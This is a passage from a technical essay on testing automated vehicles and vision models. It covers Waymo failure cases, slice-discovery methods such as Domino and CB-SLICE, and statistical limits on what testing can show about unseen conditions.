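If the middle column is the list, none of the five failures involved an unlisted condition. Most of these events also fit under a broad heading in ISO 34503 (2023), but a heading like "weather" is no evidence that anyone thought of a car driving into a flood. If conditions are described in enough detail, every event is unique and every failure counts as unlisted.

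It is more useful to ask whether an entry would have led a tester to try the case that failed. "Dark traffic light" wouldn't have led anyone to simulate hundreds of cars requesting help at once. "Stopped school bus" should have led to a test that lasted until the bus folded back its stop arm, although the car might not have classified itself as blocking anything in that test.

Koopman avoids the question of lists by defining an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common people think it is. For example, the data may not include anyone wearing shorts in winter, even though shorts are an ordinary sight. This definition is a helpful correction to companies that dismiss an embarrassing failure as rare. But he adds that any mistake an automated vehicle makes without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, so no failure could count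 against the claim that edge cases cause the failures.

The definition also fits the school-bus cases poorly. In January the remote assistant made the mistake, and in the autumn a change to the cars' predictions triggered an existing feature at the wrong moment. Neither account suggests that school buses were scarce in the training data.

### The same label, different causes

Failures that belong to the same listed condition may have little else in common. The cars that passed school buses in the autumn had wrongly calculated that they were in the way, while the car in January acted on a wrong answer from a person. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the regulator still wants to identify the causes of the incidents after the fix. In the closed lanes, Waymo says the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding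 other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better recognition alone wouldn't stop a car from entering a zone it had recognised in order to avoid another hazard.

The power cut is a larger example. Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo recorded 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area, which California defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Some of the cars were waiting for an answer about a dark traffic light. Waymo notes that others were stuck at a congested merge or behind a stationary vehicle, and that it can't always tell afterwards whether the help was necessary. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so the total is a poor measure of how badly the cars handled dark lights.

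Crash typologies that classify crashes by how the vehicles were moving just before impact have the same limitation. Their categories can be nearly exhaustive, because two vehicles can approach each other in a limited number of ways. The collision after the officer went out of view would probably be classed as a crash between two vehicles at a junction, as would crashes in which a driver ran a red light. That would be accurate, but an engineer couldn't learn from it that the car had lost track of an instruction. The school-bus failures in the recall wouldn't appear in a crash typology, because none of them ended in a collision.

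In two of the five cases, the cause lay partly outside the car. Koopman argues that remote help works only if the car detects when it needs help and the remote assistant understands the situation, has the time and means to resolve it, and makes no mistakes. During the power cut, the assistants answered too slowly, and in Austin the assistant gave a wrong answer. Testing the car's neural network on every slice of its images would not test the assistants.

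### Hindsight

The entries in the table's right-hand column were written after the failures, like the target that Hamlet and Taylor's archer paints around the arrow. Slices defined by those entries would have caught the failures, but that doesn't show that anyone could have written the entries beforehand.

Some evidence predates the power cut. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that San Francisco officials had documented dozens of unexpected stops by automated vehicles in the months before Waymo won approval for commercial service in August 2023. Emergency crews had warned that stalled vehicles could delay them. According to SFMTA, the city's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's emergency hotline in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

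These warnings covered stalled cars and slow support. At least in these accounts, none of them describes dark traffic lights causing a surge of confirmation requests. A tester who combined the warnings could have predicted what happened, but that is much easier to see now.

Waymo called the power cut a "novel challenge". The city rejects such labels because everyone knows that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen. Both may have a point, since it is easier to expect a power cut and list it than to work out and list its effects on a fleet of driverless cars.

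Hindsight is a much smaller problem when a failure happens again, because the company already has at least one real example to work from. Waymo had one in each of these three cases. It filed its school-bus recall in December 2025, and the Austin car passed a bus the following month. Waymo filed a recall for freeway construction zones in the summer of 2026, and in November California barred its cars from freeways after further incidents in such zones. In San Antonio, crews had to pull another Waymo car from high water on 4 April, 16 days before the flood that led to the recall.

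These repeated failures are the best evidence here that naming a condition doesn't ensure that the system handles it. Koopman cites a news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning, in which one trained system does everything from processing sensor data to driving, makes bad behaviour hard to correct with more training data. The recall reports don't show whether he is right.

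People can also guard against hindsight by writing down their predictions now. San Francisco warns that driverless cars could block fire crews or evacuation routes after an earthquake. If that happens after the next earthquake, the condition will already have been listed, even if the cause is a surprise. Koopman wants the city to hold a full-scale rehearsal, like the emergency exercises that American airports must run every three years, because it can expose assumptions that nobody knew they were making.

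### Which failures become public

Official records probably favor conditions that someone is already watching for. The bus in Austin had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms, and the school district documented 19 violations. A car that hesitates for a reason nobody has identified may leave no record except a complaint about a blocked street. A company filing a recall also has to describe the defect, which is hard when nobody understands the failure. News coverage may have the opposite bias, because strange events make better stories.

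Companies also control much of the data. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined at a January 2026 hearing to say how many cars had stalled in the power cut. Waymo disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later, but SFMTA still couldn't get their durations and locations. Waymo knew of two occasions when emergency crews had moved its cars by hand. The city had records of at least four incidents in which crews moved automated vehicles, and considered its own count too low. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, argues that Waymo should disclose much more about its incidents.

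When a car handles a condition well, there is no failure to report, whether or not anyone listed the condition. Olson thinks general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with odd sights, such as a person walking down the street with a disco ball, but has more trouble when it must reason about what people are doing. If he is right, cars may pass many unlisted objects safely, and recall reports can't be used to estimate how dangerous an unlisted condition is on average.

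Five cases would be too few even without these biases. If all five happened under listed conditions and were a random sample of all failures in service, unlisted conditions could still cause up to 45% of failures, because five independent draws would all miss a share that large about 5% of the time. The limit is higher if the power cut counts as unlisted. The five cases are not a random sample, because they come from one company in one country over less than a year.

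The cases show that cars can fail repeatedly in conditions their developer had already provided for, so unlisted conditions can't explain all failures in service. But the cases don't refute the claim that unlisted conditions escape evaluation, because that claim doesn't depend on how many crashes those conditions cause.

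## Can software or people find the slices that nobody defined?

After each Waymo failure, anyone could write down the narrow condition that would have caught it. Testers want to know that condition beforehand, and sometimes the evidence is already in the test results. In the umbrella example, about 14 of the roughly 74 pedestrians the detector missed were carrying umbrellas. Anyone who thought to look at those 14 images together would see the problem.

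Slice discovery is the search for slices that nobody has defined. To be useful, a slice must be a group on which the model does badly, and its members must share something a person can recognise. Either condition is easy to meet alone. The set of all the model's errors meets the first, and a set of red cars meets the second.

Searching by eye is slow. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues used a standard image network to pick out the cars in 50,000 photographs. The network made 155 mistakes, and they invite the reader to scroll through all of them looking for a pattern. Several are cars labeled as something else. Their program, Domino, found groups of car interiors, off-road driving, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. It also returned a group whose members seem to have nothing in common.

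### Domino, step by step

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) first turns every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image's content. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images to give similar embeddings to an image and a phrase that describes it. The embedding of a racing car photograph is therefore close to those of other racing car photographs and to that of the phrase "racing car".

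Domino then sorts the images into 25 clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. For an image with embedding z, true label y and prediction ŷ, the program calculates

Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(z | Sⱼ) · P(y | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where the sum runs over the clusters Sⱼ, and it adjusts the clusters to make this as large as possible across all the images. The number γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with appearance. If γ is zero, the program groups images by appearance alone. If γ is very large, it separates missed cars from detected ones, but the missed cars in a cluster may have little else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10. The program keeps the clusters in which the labels and predictions differ most.

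The last step is to describe each cluster in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average for the class, so that it doesn't describe a cluster of cars simply as "car". It then picks the closest phrase from thousands of candidates. In some tests, the candidates came from the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. Although Domino doesn't need a list of conditions to form a cluster, it can only describe the cluster with a phrase from its list of candidates.

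### Finding planted groups

Nobody knows every group on which a real model fails, so nobody can count how many a program has missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues avoided this problem by creating such groups deliberately. In one example, they chose 30,000 celebrity photographs in which neckties and eyeglasses usually went together, then trained a network to recognise neckties. The network learned to rely on the glasses. It correctly classified 99.1% of all the people without neckties, but only about half of those who wore glasses. (They report 51.9% for the second group, but their printed code counts the wrong answers there, which would make it 48.1%.) Their program, Domino, found this group. The ten most typical images in one of its clusters all showed someone with glasses and no tie.

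They repeated this with 1,235 models trained on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The weakness came from a misleading correlation like the one with glasses in 706 cases, from wrong labels within a group in 327, and from a group that was rare in the training data in 202. Domino identified 36% of the planted groups, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

In the photographs, a much simpler method did better than Domino on the misleading correlations. It sorts the images into correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. This makes sense, because most of the people on whom the network wrongly detects a necktie will be wearing glasses. Domino did better on the other two kinds of group, although rare groups were generally the hardest to find.

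The 36% may not match performance in real use. It may be too low, because a trained network can have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a program that finds one of those instead gets no credit. It may also be too high, because the researchers kept only models with a clear drop in accuracy on the planted group. Every planted group was also based on something people had already labeled, so the test can't show how well a program finds conditions that nobody has listed. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) object that such benchmarks may overlook failures that the labels don't capture.

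### Newer methods

Yu and colleagues use a different search, in which a program links each image to the images most like it, then selects a set of limited size with large errors and many links between its members. They tested it alongside two other discovery programs, Spotlight and PlaneSpot, on 886 models from the public version of the Domino benchmark. The table gives the average precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical images in the discovered group that belong to the planted one.

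| Source of the weakness | PlaneSpot | Spotlight | Domino | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation | 26.1% | 32.3% | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare group | 18.1% | 28.7% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels | 29.4% | 43.2% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

These averages don't measure the share of rare groups that a program finds. An average of 50% could mean five correct images out of ten in every test, or all ten in half the tests and none in the rest. The new program does better than Domino on this benchmark, but the table doesn't show that it finds 61% of rare groups.

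Yu and colleagues also tried the program on models with no planted weakness. On road images, a detector's average precision for pedestrians (a score that reflects both misses and false alarms) was 71.4% overall and 53.8% in the group the program found. The sample images from this group were all taken at night. This is a real weakness, but any tester who had defined a night slice would have found it too.

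On celebrity portraits, a network that recognises blond hair correctly classified 98.2% of people without it, but only 75.7% of the group that the program found. The images in this group showed women in 20th-century styles. The dataset records 40 attributes for each portrait, but a vintage look isn't one of them, so no slice based on those attributes would have isolated this group.

*CB-SLICE* reports even higher precision, between 78% and 100% on four image sets, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same networks. The method needs a network that first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size or the background, and then uses them to predict the class. CB-SLICE clusters only the images that the network got wrong, based on their concept scores, and describes each cluster by the concepts that contributed most to forming it.

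The test was easier than Domino's in several ways. Each image set had only two known weak groups, eight in all. The method clusters only the errors, which removes correctly classified images that might otherwise dilute a group. The paper suggests this as a reason for the method's advantage. The list of concepts the network had learned also included those that define the known groups. According to the paper, the method may work less well when the list is incomplete.

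One of its results shows how a known slice can miss the cause of a failure. Researchers had long used "land birds on water" as a weak group, but the network classified about 80% of these birds correctly. In one cluster of errors, the network had wrongly predicted that the bird was medium-sized, which in the training data usually meant a water bird. A slice based only on the background would have mixed these birds with many that the network classified correctly.

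A program with high precision may also have found only part of a group. It can score 100% by returning ten correct images from a group of thousands. Recall, the share of the true group that the program recovers, would show the shortfall, but earlier work mostly reports precision. *GH-ESD* explains that this is because recall depends heavily on how strictly the researcher matches discovered groups to true ones. Ten good examples may be enough for a developer to diagnose a fault, but someone writing a safety case needs to know how many groups the program missed.

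### What people make of the groups

Before a cluster can be used as a slice, a person has to look at its images and describe what they share, and the description may be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often this happens. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on a network that recognises objects in everyday photographs to get 40 groups of images. As a naive baseline, they formed 20 more groups by picking misclassified images at random.

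Fifteen computer science students each studied 12 of these groups. They saw 20 images from each group and wrote down where they thought the network did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza". Three students saw each group, which produced 180 hypotheses in total. The researchers looked for images that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy on that type of object.

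By this measure, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's and 35% from the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped people more than random errors did, but about a quarter of the hypotheses they formed with it were still wrong.

These percentages leave out 44 of the 180 hypotheses, because the researchers couldn't find at least 15 matching images for each. Some of those hypotheses probably described rare groups, which a tester is least likely to have noticed already. The researchers also drew the matching images from the same pool the programs searched, which may have made the hypotheses look slightly better than they were.

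Johnson and colleagues found no sign that a hypothesis is more reliable when it fits most of the images in the group. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from the two programs. The researchers think the programs may pick out the failures within a group even when the model does no worse on the group as a whole. Suppose a network misses 10% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind a fence. If the data contain 200 giraffes behind fences, the network will miss about 20 of them, enough to fill the screen and convince a viewer that fences are the problem.

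People also disagreed about what they saw. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two programs, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could benefit from this disagreement by discussing several hypotheses. They also suggest tools that look for counterexamples, such as giraffes behind fences that the network did find.

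### Searching a list of named attributes

Gannamaneni and colleagues avoid the problem of naming a group by building groups from attributes that already have names. They argue that developers who don't know what a weak group has in common also don't know what new data to collect. They search attributes, alone and in pairs, from a list that safety experts might use to describe the operational design domain (ODD), then rank the resulting groups by error rate and size.

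To correct for CLIP's labeling errors, the researchers check 60 images by hand for each attribute and adjust the network's failure rate. Suppose half the images labeled "hat" show no hat. If the network fails on 33% of the images labeled "hat" but only 3% of people without hats, it must fail on 63% of people with hats, because the average of 63% and 3% is 33%. This calculation assumes that the network is no more likely to fail on an image when CLIP has mislabeled it. The researchers' own experiments show that this isn't always true, and a dark or blurred image may well cause errors in both CLIP and the network.

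They compared their method with Domino on the network that often failed to recognise a person in photographs of celebrities wearing hats. The seven worst groups their method found all involved hats. The worst group Domino found was too broad to suggest a single cause, with 11,726 photographs and 64% of the network's errors. It overlapped little with the five worst groups based on the dataset's own labels. This comparison favors a search through labeled attributes, since the correct answers came from the same kind of list.

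A developer can use the result of this approach immediately. "Women wearing hats" describes the photographs to collect, while a cluster of 11,726 faces needs further study. However, the search can find a hidden subgroup only if the listed attributes can describe it. If hats had not been on the list, the method might have found slightly higher error rates in several other groups, but it couldn't have identified hats as the cause. Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that the other methods could find more novel weaknesses.

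### People who try to make the model fail

People can also look for failures outside the test data. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2015) turned this into a game in which paid online workers looked for web pages that a classifier would get wrong, such as pages with hate speech that it labeled harmless. The reward grew with the size of the error, so workers earned the most for pages on which the classifier was confident and wrong.

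The workers found more errors than standard methods did, including many more that the classifier had made with high confidence. These errors seemed to belong to coherent areas that the classifier had missed, rather than being isolated. The main advantage of this approach is that workers can find errors on pages that nobody had put in a test set. But it works best when new cases are easy to find, as when workers can search the web for hate speech. It is harder to use for cases that someone would have to stage, such as a horse crossing a motorway in fog.

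Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed guided exploration, which requires less human work because people only judge cases that the software selects from existing data. The software chooses among groups of cases much as a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. If the person has found six errors in ten cases from one group and none in ten from another, the software will mostly return to the first, but it will still try groups that have had few checks.

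Neither method measures how common the failures are. If workers submit 50 pages with the same slang term, the term may be common, or the first worker may just have told the others about it.

### Search with language models and generated images

Language models can help make the list. Hüger used one to propose risky conditions for a pedestrian detector, and Czarnecki used several to propose road hazards. Gannamaneni and colleagues describe HiBug, a program that uses a language model to assign attributes to the images in a dataset. HiBug's successor, HiBug2, had a precision between 20% and 60% in the tests reported in *CB-SLICE*. A better language model may suggest attributes that the tester would have overlooked, but the program can still search only the attributes on the list.

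Image generators can produce scenes that nobody has photographed. PromptAttack, another method that Gannamaneni and colleagues describe, generates images that match attributes from the ODD and looks for ones the model fails on. A tester could use it to generate an image of a child running straight across the road at dusk, even if the test data contained no such image.

Generated images are therefore a promising way to test missing combinations, but a person or program has to specify the combination first. Gannamaneni and colleagues also warn that generated images may differ from real ones in ways that bias the result. A failure on a generated image could come from an oddity in the image rather than from the child or the dusk, and a success doesn't prove that the detector would find a real child.

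### What the search can't see

A program that searches existing data can't find a group that has no examples in the data, and it may miss a group that has only a few. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Spotlight with a minimum group size of 2% of the data, as its developers recommend. In the umbrella example, 2% is 240 of the 12,000 pedestrians. Only 24 pedestrians carry umbrellas, so they could make up at most a tenth of any group that Spotlight returned, and a person looking at the group's images might not notice them.

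The embedding also has to capture what distinguishes the group from other images, or the program will put them together. In Domino's tests on photographs, replacing the tested network's own internal features with CLIP's embeddings raised precision by nearly 15 points. But Gannamaneni and colleagues report that CLIP describes pedestrians less accurately in poor light, in complex poses and when something partly hides them, which is when a tester most needs accurate descriptions.

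An embedding learned from captions may miss differences that people rarely mention, such as the balance of fine and coarse detail in an X-ray, which Halimi and colleagues used to find weak groups. A specialised embedding can help. On X-rays with simulated predictions, one trained on medical images and reports raised Domino's precision from about 70% to 77%. But whoever chooses the embedding is also deciding which differences might matter.

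The program also depends on the labels in the data, because it registers an error only when the model's prediction differs from the label. If the people who labeled the images marked electric-scooter riders as pedestrians, and the detector does the same, the program finds no error. Even if thousands of images contained these riders and the detector was wrong about how fast every one of them would move, no cluster would stand out.

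### False alarms and missed groups

Chance can make the worst of 15 groups look weak, and the problem is far greater when a program examines thousands. Taking 100 yes-or-no attributes one or two at a time gives 20,000 groups. If, as before, a model fails on 10% of cases in every group and each group has 50 test cases, about 490 groups will show a failure rate of 20% or more by chance.

A stricter rule removes the false alarms but also hides real problems. To keep the expected number of false alarms among the 20,000 groups below one, the tester would have to ignore any group with fewer than 16 failures in 50 cases. A group with a true failure rate of 20%, twice the average, would reach 16 failures only about 3% of the time. Retesting the suspicious groups on fresh data avoids this trade-off, but those data are hardest to collect for rare groups.

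Searching larger combinations also takes more computing. If a group can combine any number of the 100 attributes, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible groups, far too many to check one by one. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) examines whether a cleverer search could avoid checking every group. The paper is about fairness, where a model can treat men and women equally, and each race equally, while treating some combination of sex and race badly, much as the camera failed only when it faced a low sun.

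Finding a group with unusually many errors is provably as hard as weak agnostic learning, a known problem in learning theory. In that problem, a program has to find a rule that predicts a label slightly better than chance, even though no available rule may predict it perfectly. The two problems are related because a rule that picks out a group with unusually many errors also predicts where the errors will be. There is strong theoretical evidence that, even for some simple families of rules, no method can solve weak agnostic learning quickly in every case.

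This result is about the worst case, and real failures may be much easier to find. Kearns and colleagues got useful results from a fast approximate search on real data. But when an approximate search finds nothing, weak groups may still exist. A tester who reports "no weak groups found" should therefore also report which groups the program could have found, and how large and how weak a group must be for the program to find it reliably.

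### Which gaps the search narrows

Slice discovery is most useful for finding hidden subgroups. It can also reveal a bad combination that nobody planned to test, but only if that combination appears in the data.

Software can also help find unlisted conditions. The portraits with a vintage look show that it can group images that share a feature missing from the records, which a person can then add to the list. This is an exception to the claim that unanticipated conditions escape evaluation. But it requires enough examples in the data, labels that reveal the errors, an embedding that keeps the examples close together, and a person who recognises what they share. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give people a false sense of security about the groups the tools miss. They advise developers to keep running standard tests on accurately labeled, representative data.

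## How much can be inferred about conditions never seen in testing?

A representative sample can limit how often a system fails in conditions that nobody has found, which no search for slices can do. To see how, take the weighted sum of failure rates for slices that don't overlap, and add a term for everything outside them:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + u·rᵤ,

where wᵢ and rᵢ are slice i's share of real operation and its failure rate. The share that falls outside everything tested is u, and the system fails there at an unknown rate rᵤ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. This share has to include cases that nominally belong to a slice but are of a kind missing from its test data, such as scooter riders in the daylight slice.

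Slice tests measure the failure rates rᵢ, and developers can estimate the shares wᵢ from recorded driving. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) describes one way to do this. Software tags activities such as braking and changing lanes, searches for the combination of tags that defines a type of scenario, and counts how many times per hour that type occurs. An unlisted condition has no tag, so the software can't count it.

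The last term can easily be larger than all the others combined. Suppose the tested slices make up 99.9% of driving and the car fails in each of them at most once in 100,000 situations. Together they add at most 0.001% to the failure rate, but the remaining 0.1% of driving could add up to 0.1%. Making the limit for every tested slice ten times stricter would lower the highest possible failure rate only from about 0.101% to 0.1001%.

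### Three divided by n

Testers can put an upper limit on the sum R, the probability that a trial fails, without knowing any of its parts. If they draw n trials at random from real operation, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − R)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when R is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So if all n trials succeed, they can be 95% confident that R is below 3/n. *MC^2* (2022), a work on software testing, calls this the "Rule-of-3".

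After 30,000 random drives without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 10,000 drives. Calculating this limit doesn't require a list of conditions, because random drives include unlisted conditions too, and their contribution to the failure rate, u·rᵤ, can't exceed the total. This is the best reply to the claim that unanticipated conditions escape evaluation entirely, although the sample measures them only as part of a total and doesn't reveal what they are. A condition that always causes a crash may still exist if it arises on fewer than one drive in 10,000.

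The rule requires independent trials, so 30,000 drives along one street in one week would not be enough. The roads and the system must also stay as they were during the test, and somebody must notice every failure. Waymo's August 2025 software release introduced the school-bus fault, so failure-free miles on the previous release would have been misleading evidence about the new one.

The rule also fails if the testers choose the cases. If they add extra night and rain images, they can correct for this by weighting each slice by its real share. But nobody knows the right weight for an unlisted condition, which may be more or less common in the chosen images than on the road. If testers stage every case on a closed track, the condition may have no chance of appearing, and a million successes there would put no limit on u·rᵤ. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, notes that closed-course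 testing and simulation only test "things you have thought of". Developers can still collect extra cases of listed conditions if they also keep a separate random sample.

### How long the test would have to be

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that an automated vehicle as safe as a human driver would have a fatal accident about once in 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least that safe, a developer would need 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day would take more than eight years to cover that distance, and their software would have to stay the same throughout.

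A vehicle exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of completing those miles without a death, while one ten times safer would have a 74% chance. Koopman suggests testing for three to ten times the target distance between accidents. For a target of 100 million miles, he arrives at a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

Measuring the fatality rate takes even more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. An estimate to within about 20% needs roughly 100 deaths, which means 10 billion miles at the fatality rate of human drivers. The events that matter are so rare that most of the data contain little information about them, a general problem that Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity."

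The rarity of safety-critical events affects training too. A network learns by adjusting its weights in a direction estimated from examples, and ordinary driving contributes little to that estimate for safety-critical events. Under Liu and Feng's assumptions, if one example in a million is informative, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times what it would be if calculated from the informative examples alone.

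Importance sampling is a partial remedy. A simulator produces dangerous events more often than they occur on the road, and the tester gives each result less weight to compensate. If cars cut in 100 times as often in the simulator, each cut-in gets a hundredth of the weight. This can greatly reduce the amount of testing, but the tester must know how much more likely the simulator has made each event. No weight can compensate for an event that the simulator never produces. Liu and Feng report that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most applications to automated vehicles have been limited to simple scenarios.

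### Littlewood and Strigini on the practical ceiling

The standard treatment of this problem, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), covers critical software in general. It examines requirements such as the one for airliners, which allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini considered this requirement reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

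They asked what an assessor should believe after t₀ hours of testing without a failure. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the software has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing, and a 95% chance of running for another 53. An assessor would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before the software had an even chance of surviving another billion. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total testing time required.

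An assessor who already has good reason to trust the software needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that prior belief. In one example, the assessor wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only 1,000, and so essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. A developer's record is a weak basis for such a belief. If all ten products built with a method were satisfactory, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product will be satisfactory is 11/12, or about 92%.

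Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can introduce a worse fault, and they see no way to rule this out except another long run without failure.

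Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they set no fixed limit on what testing can establish, although some later writers took them to have shown that it can't support a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Faster computers now allow very long simulated tests, but it then matters more whether the test equipment, and the check that decides if each result is correct, can be trusted.

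### Estimating what is still unseen

The 3/n rule uses only the number of failures, but testers can usually also record what kind of situation each trial involved. If they keep meeting new kinds, they have probably missed many others.

In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to turn this into a number. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his wartime work with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind, is

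number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

If testers record 1,000 unusual situations and 12 kinds appear only once, the next unusual situation has about a 1.2% chance of being new.

An existing observation, chosen at random, can be treated as if it were the next one. It would have been new if and only if no other observation in the set is of its kind. The share of observations that are the only one of their kind therefore estimates how often another observation would be new.

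A kind with probability pᵢ is missing from n observations with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected unseen mass (the total probability of the missing kinds) is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n + 1 observations is n + 1 times the same sum. Dividing that number by n + 1 therefore gives exactly the expected unseen mass after n observations, as *Forking* (2026) sets out in an analysis of language-model training.

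The Good–Turing estimate requires independent observations from a distribution that doesn't change, but no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are. It can therefore give coverage as a percentage without a known total, which some other measures can't. De Gelder and colleagues, for example, criticise a metric that counts distinct sequences of manoeuvres, because nobody can calculate the percentage covered without knowing how many sequences exist.

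### Koopman's two cases

Koopman uses two imaginary cases to show why the number of kinds of surprise matters. In both, a vehicle meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. They see about 1,000 surprises and, with luck, fix the cause of each one. The cases differ only in how many equally likely kinds of surprise there are.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
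|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one given kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Estimated unseen mass | Close to 0% | About 99% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Probably no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

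If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the developers see each about ten times and can expect to have fixed them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they have fixed about 1% of them after the same number of miles and roughly ten times as many repairs. To halve the rate of surprises, they would then need to drive about 69 billion miles and fix everything they found.

It is much easier to tell these cases apart than to fix the harder one. After 50 million miles, the developers would have seen about 50 surprises. The chance that all 50 are different kinds is about 99% if there are 100,000 kinds, but only about three in ten million if there are 100. So a developer who sees no repeats among 50 surprises has an early warning that fixing them one by one won't work.

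Some kinds of real surprise are more common than others, and a mixture of common and rare kinds can make early progress misleading. Suppose half of all surprises come from 100 common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones. After a billion miles, fixing every kind seen would double the distance between surprises to about two million miles. Another billion miles would add only about 1%, though the developers might expect a similar improvement. They could have seen the problem from the Good–Turing estimate, because about half of the first 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind.

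Real traffic may have a heavy tail (a large total probability spread over very many rare kinds of events), but this is an empirical question, and Koopman puts a question mark after the term on his slide. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving vehicles until they fail and fixing each failure. It proposes that vehicles should also detect when they meet something unexpected, so that they can stay safe without prior knowledge of it.

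### Have the testers met every type of scenario?

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, address the narrower question of how many recorded scenarios a developer needs before concluding that a list of scenario types is complete. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers someone must buy to complete an album.

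The developer sorts the recordings into types and calculates how common each type is. The developer then adds a type that nobody has seen, chooses a probability p for it, and scales down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. A computer runs many simulations, each drawing random scenarios until every type has appeared, including the unseen one. If the developer has more real scenarios than were drawn in 99% of the simulations, Hauer and colleagues conclude that the list contains every type at least as common as p.

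In one example, a developer has 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. The method requires 46,561 scenarios if p is one in 10,000, so the developer can stop, but it requires 512,982 if p is one in 100,000, so the developer must continue. The frequencies are invented, as they are in three of the study's four examples, and Hauer and colleagues admit that they could be far from reality.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, a simple formula can largely replace the simulation. A type with probability p has a 99% chance of appearing within about 4.6/p scenarios, which is 46,000 for a probability of one in 10,000 and 460,000 for one in 100,000. Their figure for the rarer type is about 11% higher, although two of their other examples match the formula. For 95% confidence, the number of scenarios needed is about 3/p, which is the 3/n rule solved for n.

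A more serious limitation is that the test considers only one missing type at a time. A thousand unlisted types, each with a probability of one in 100,000, would together make up 1% of all scenarios. The developer could meet the requirement for types as common as one in 10,000 and still have missed most of these rarer types.

The same mathematics supports a stronger conclusion if the developer finishes the list first and then collects new recordings to check it. If 30,000 new scenarios in a row fit the list, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the total probability of all unlisted types is at most 0.01%. The 50,000 scenarios in the motorway example were not an independent check, because the list grew from 15 types to 45 as the data grew from 1,000 scenarios to 50,000.

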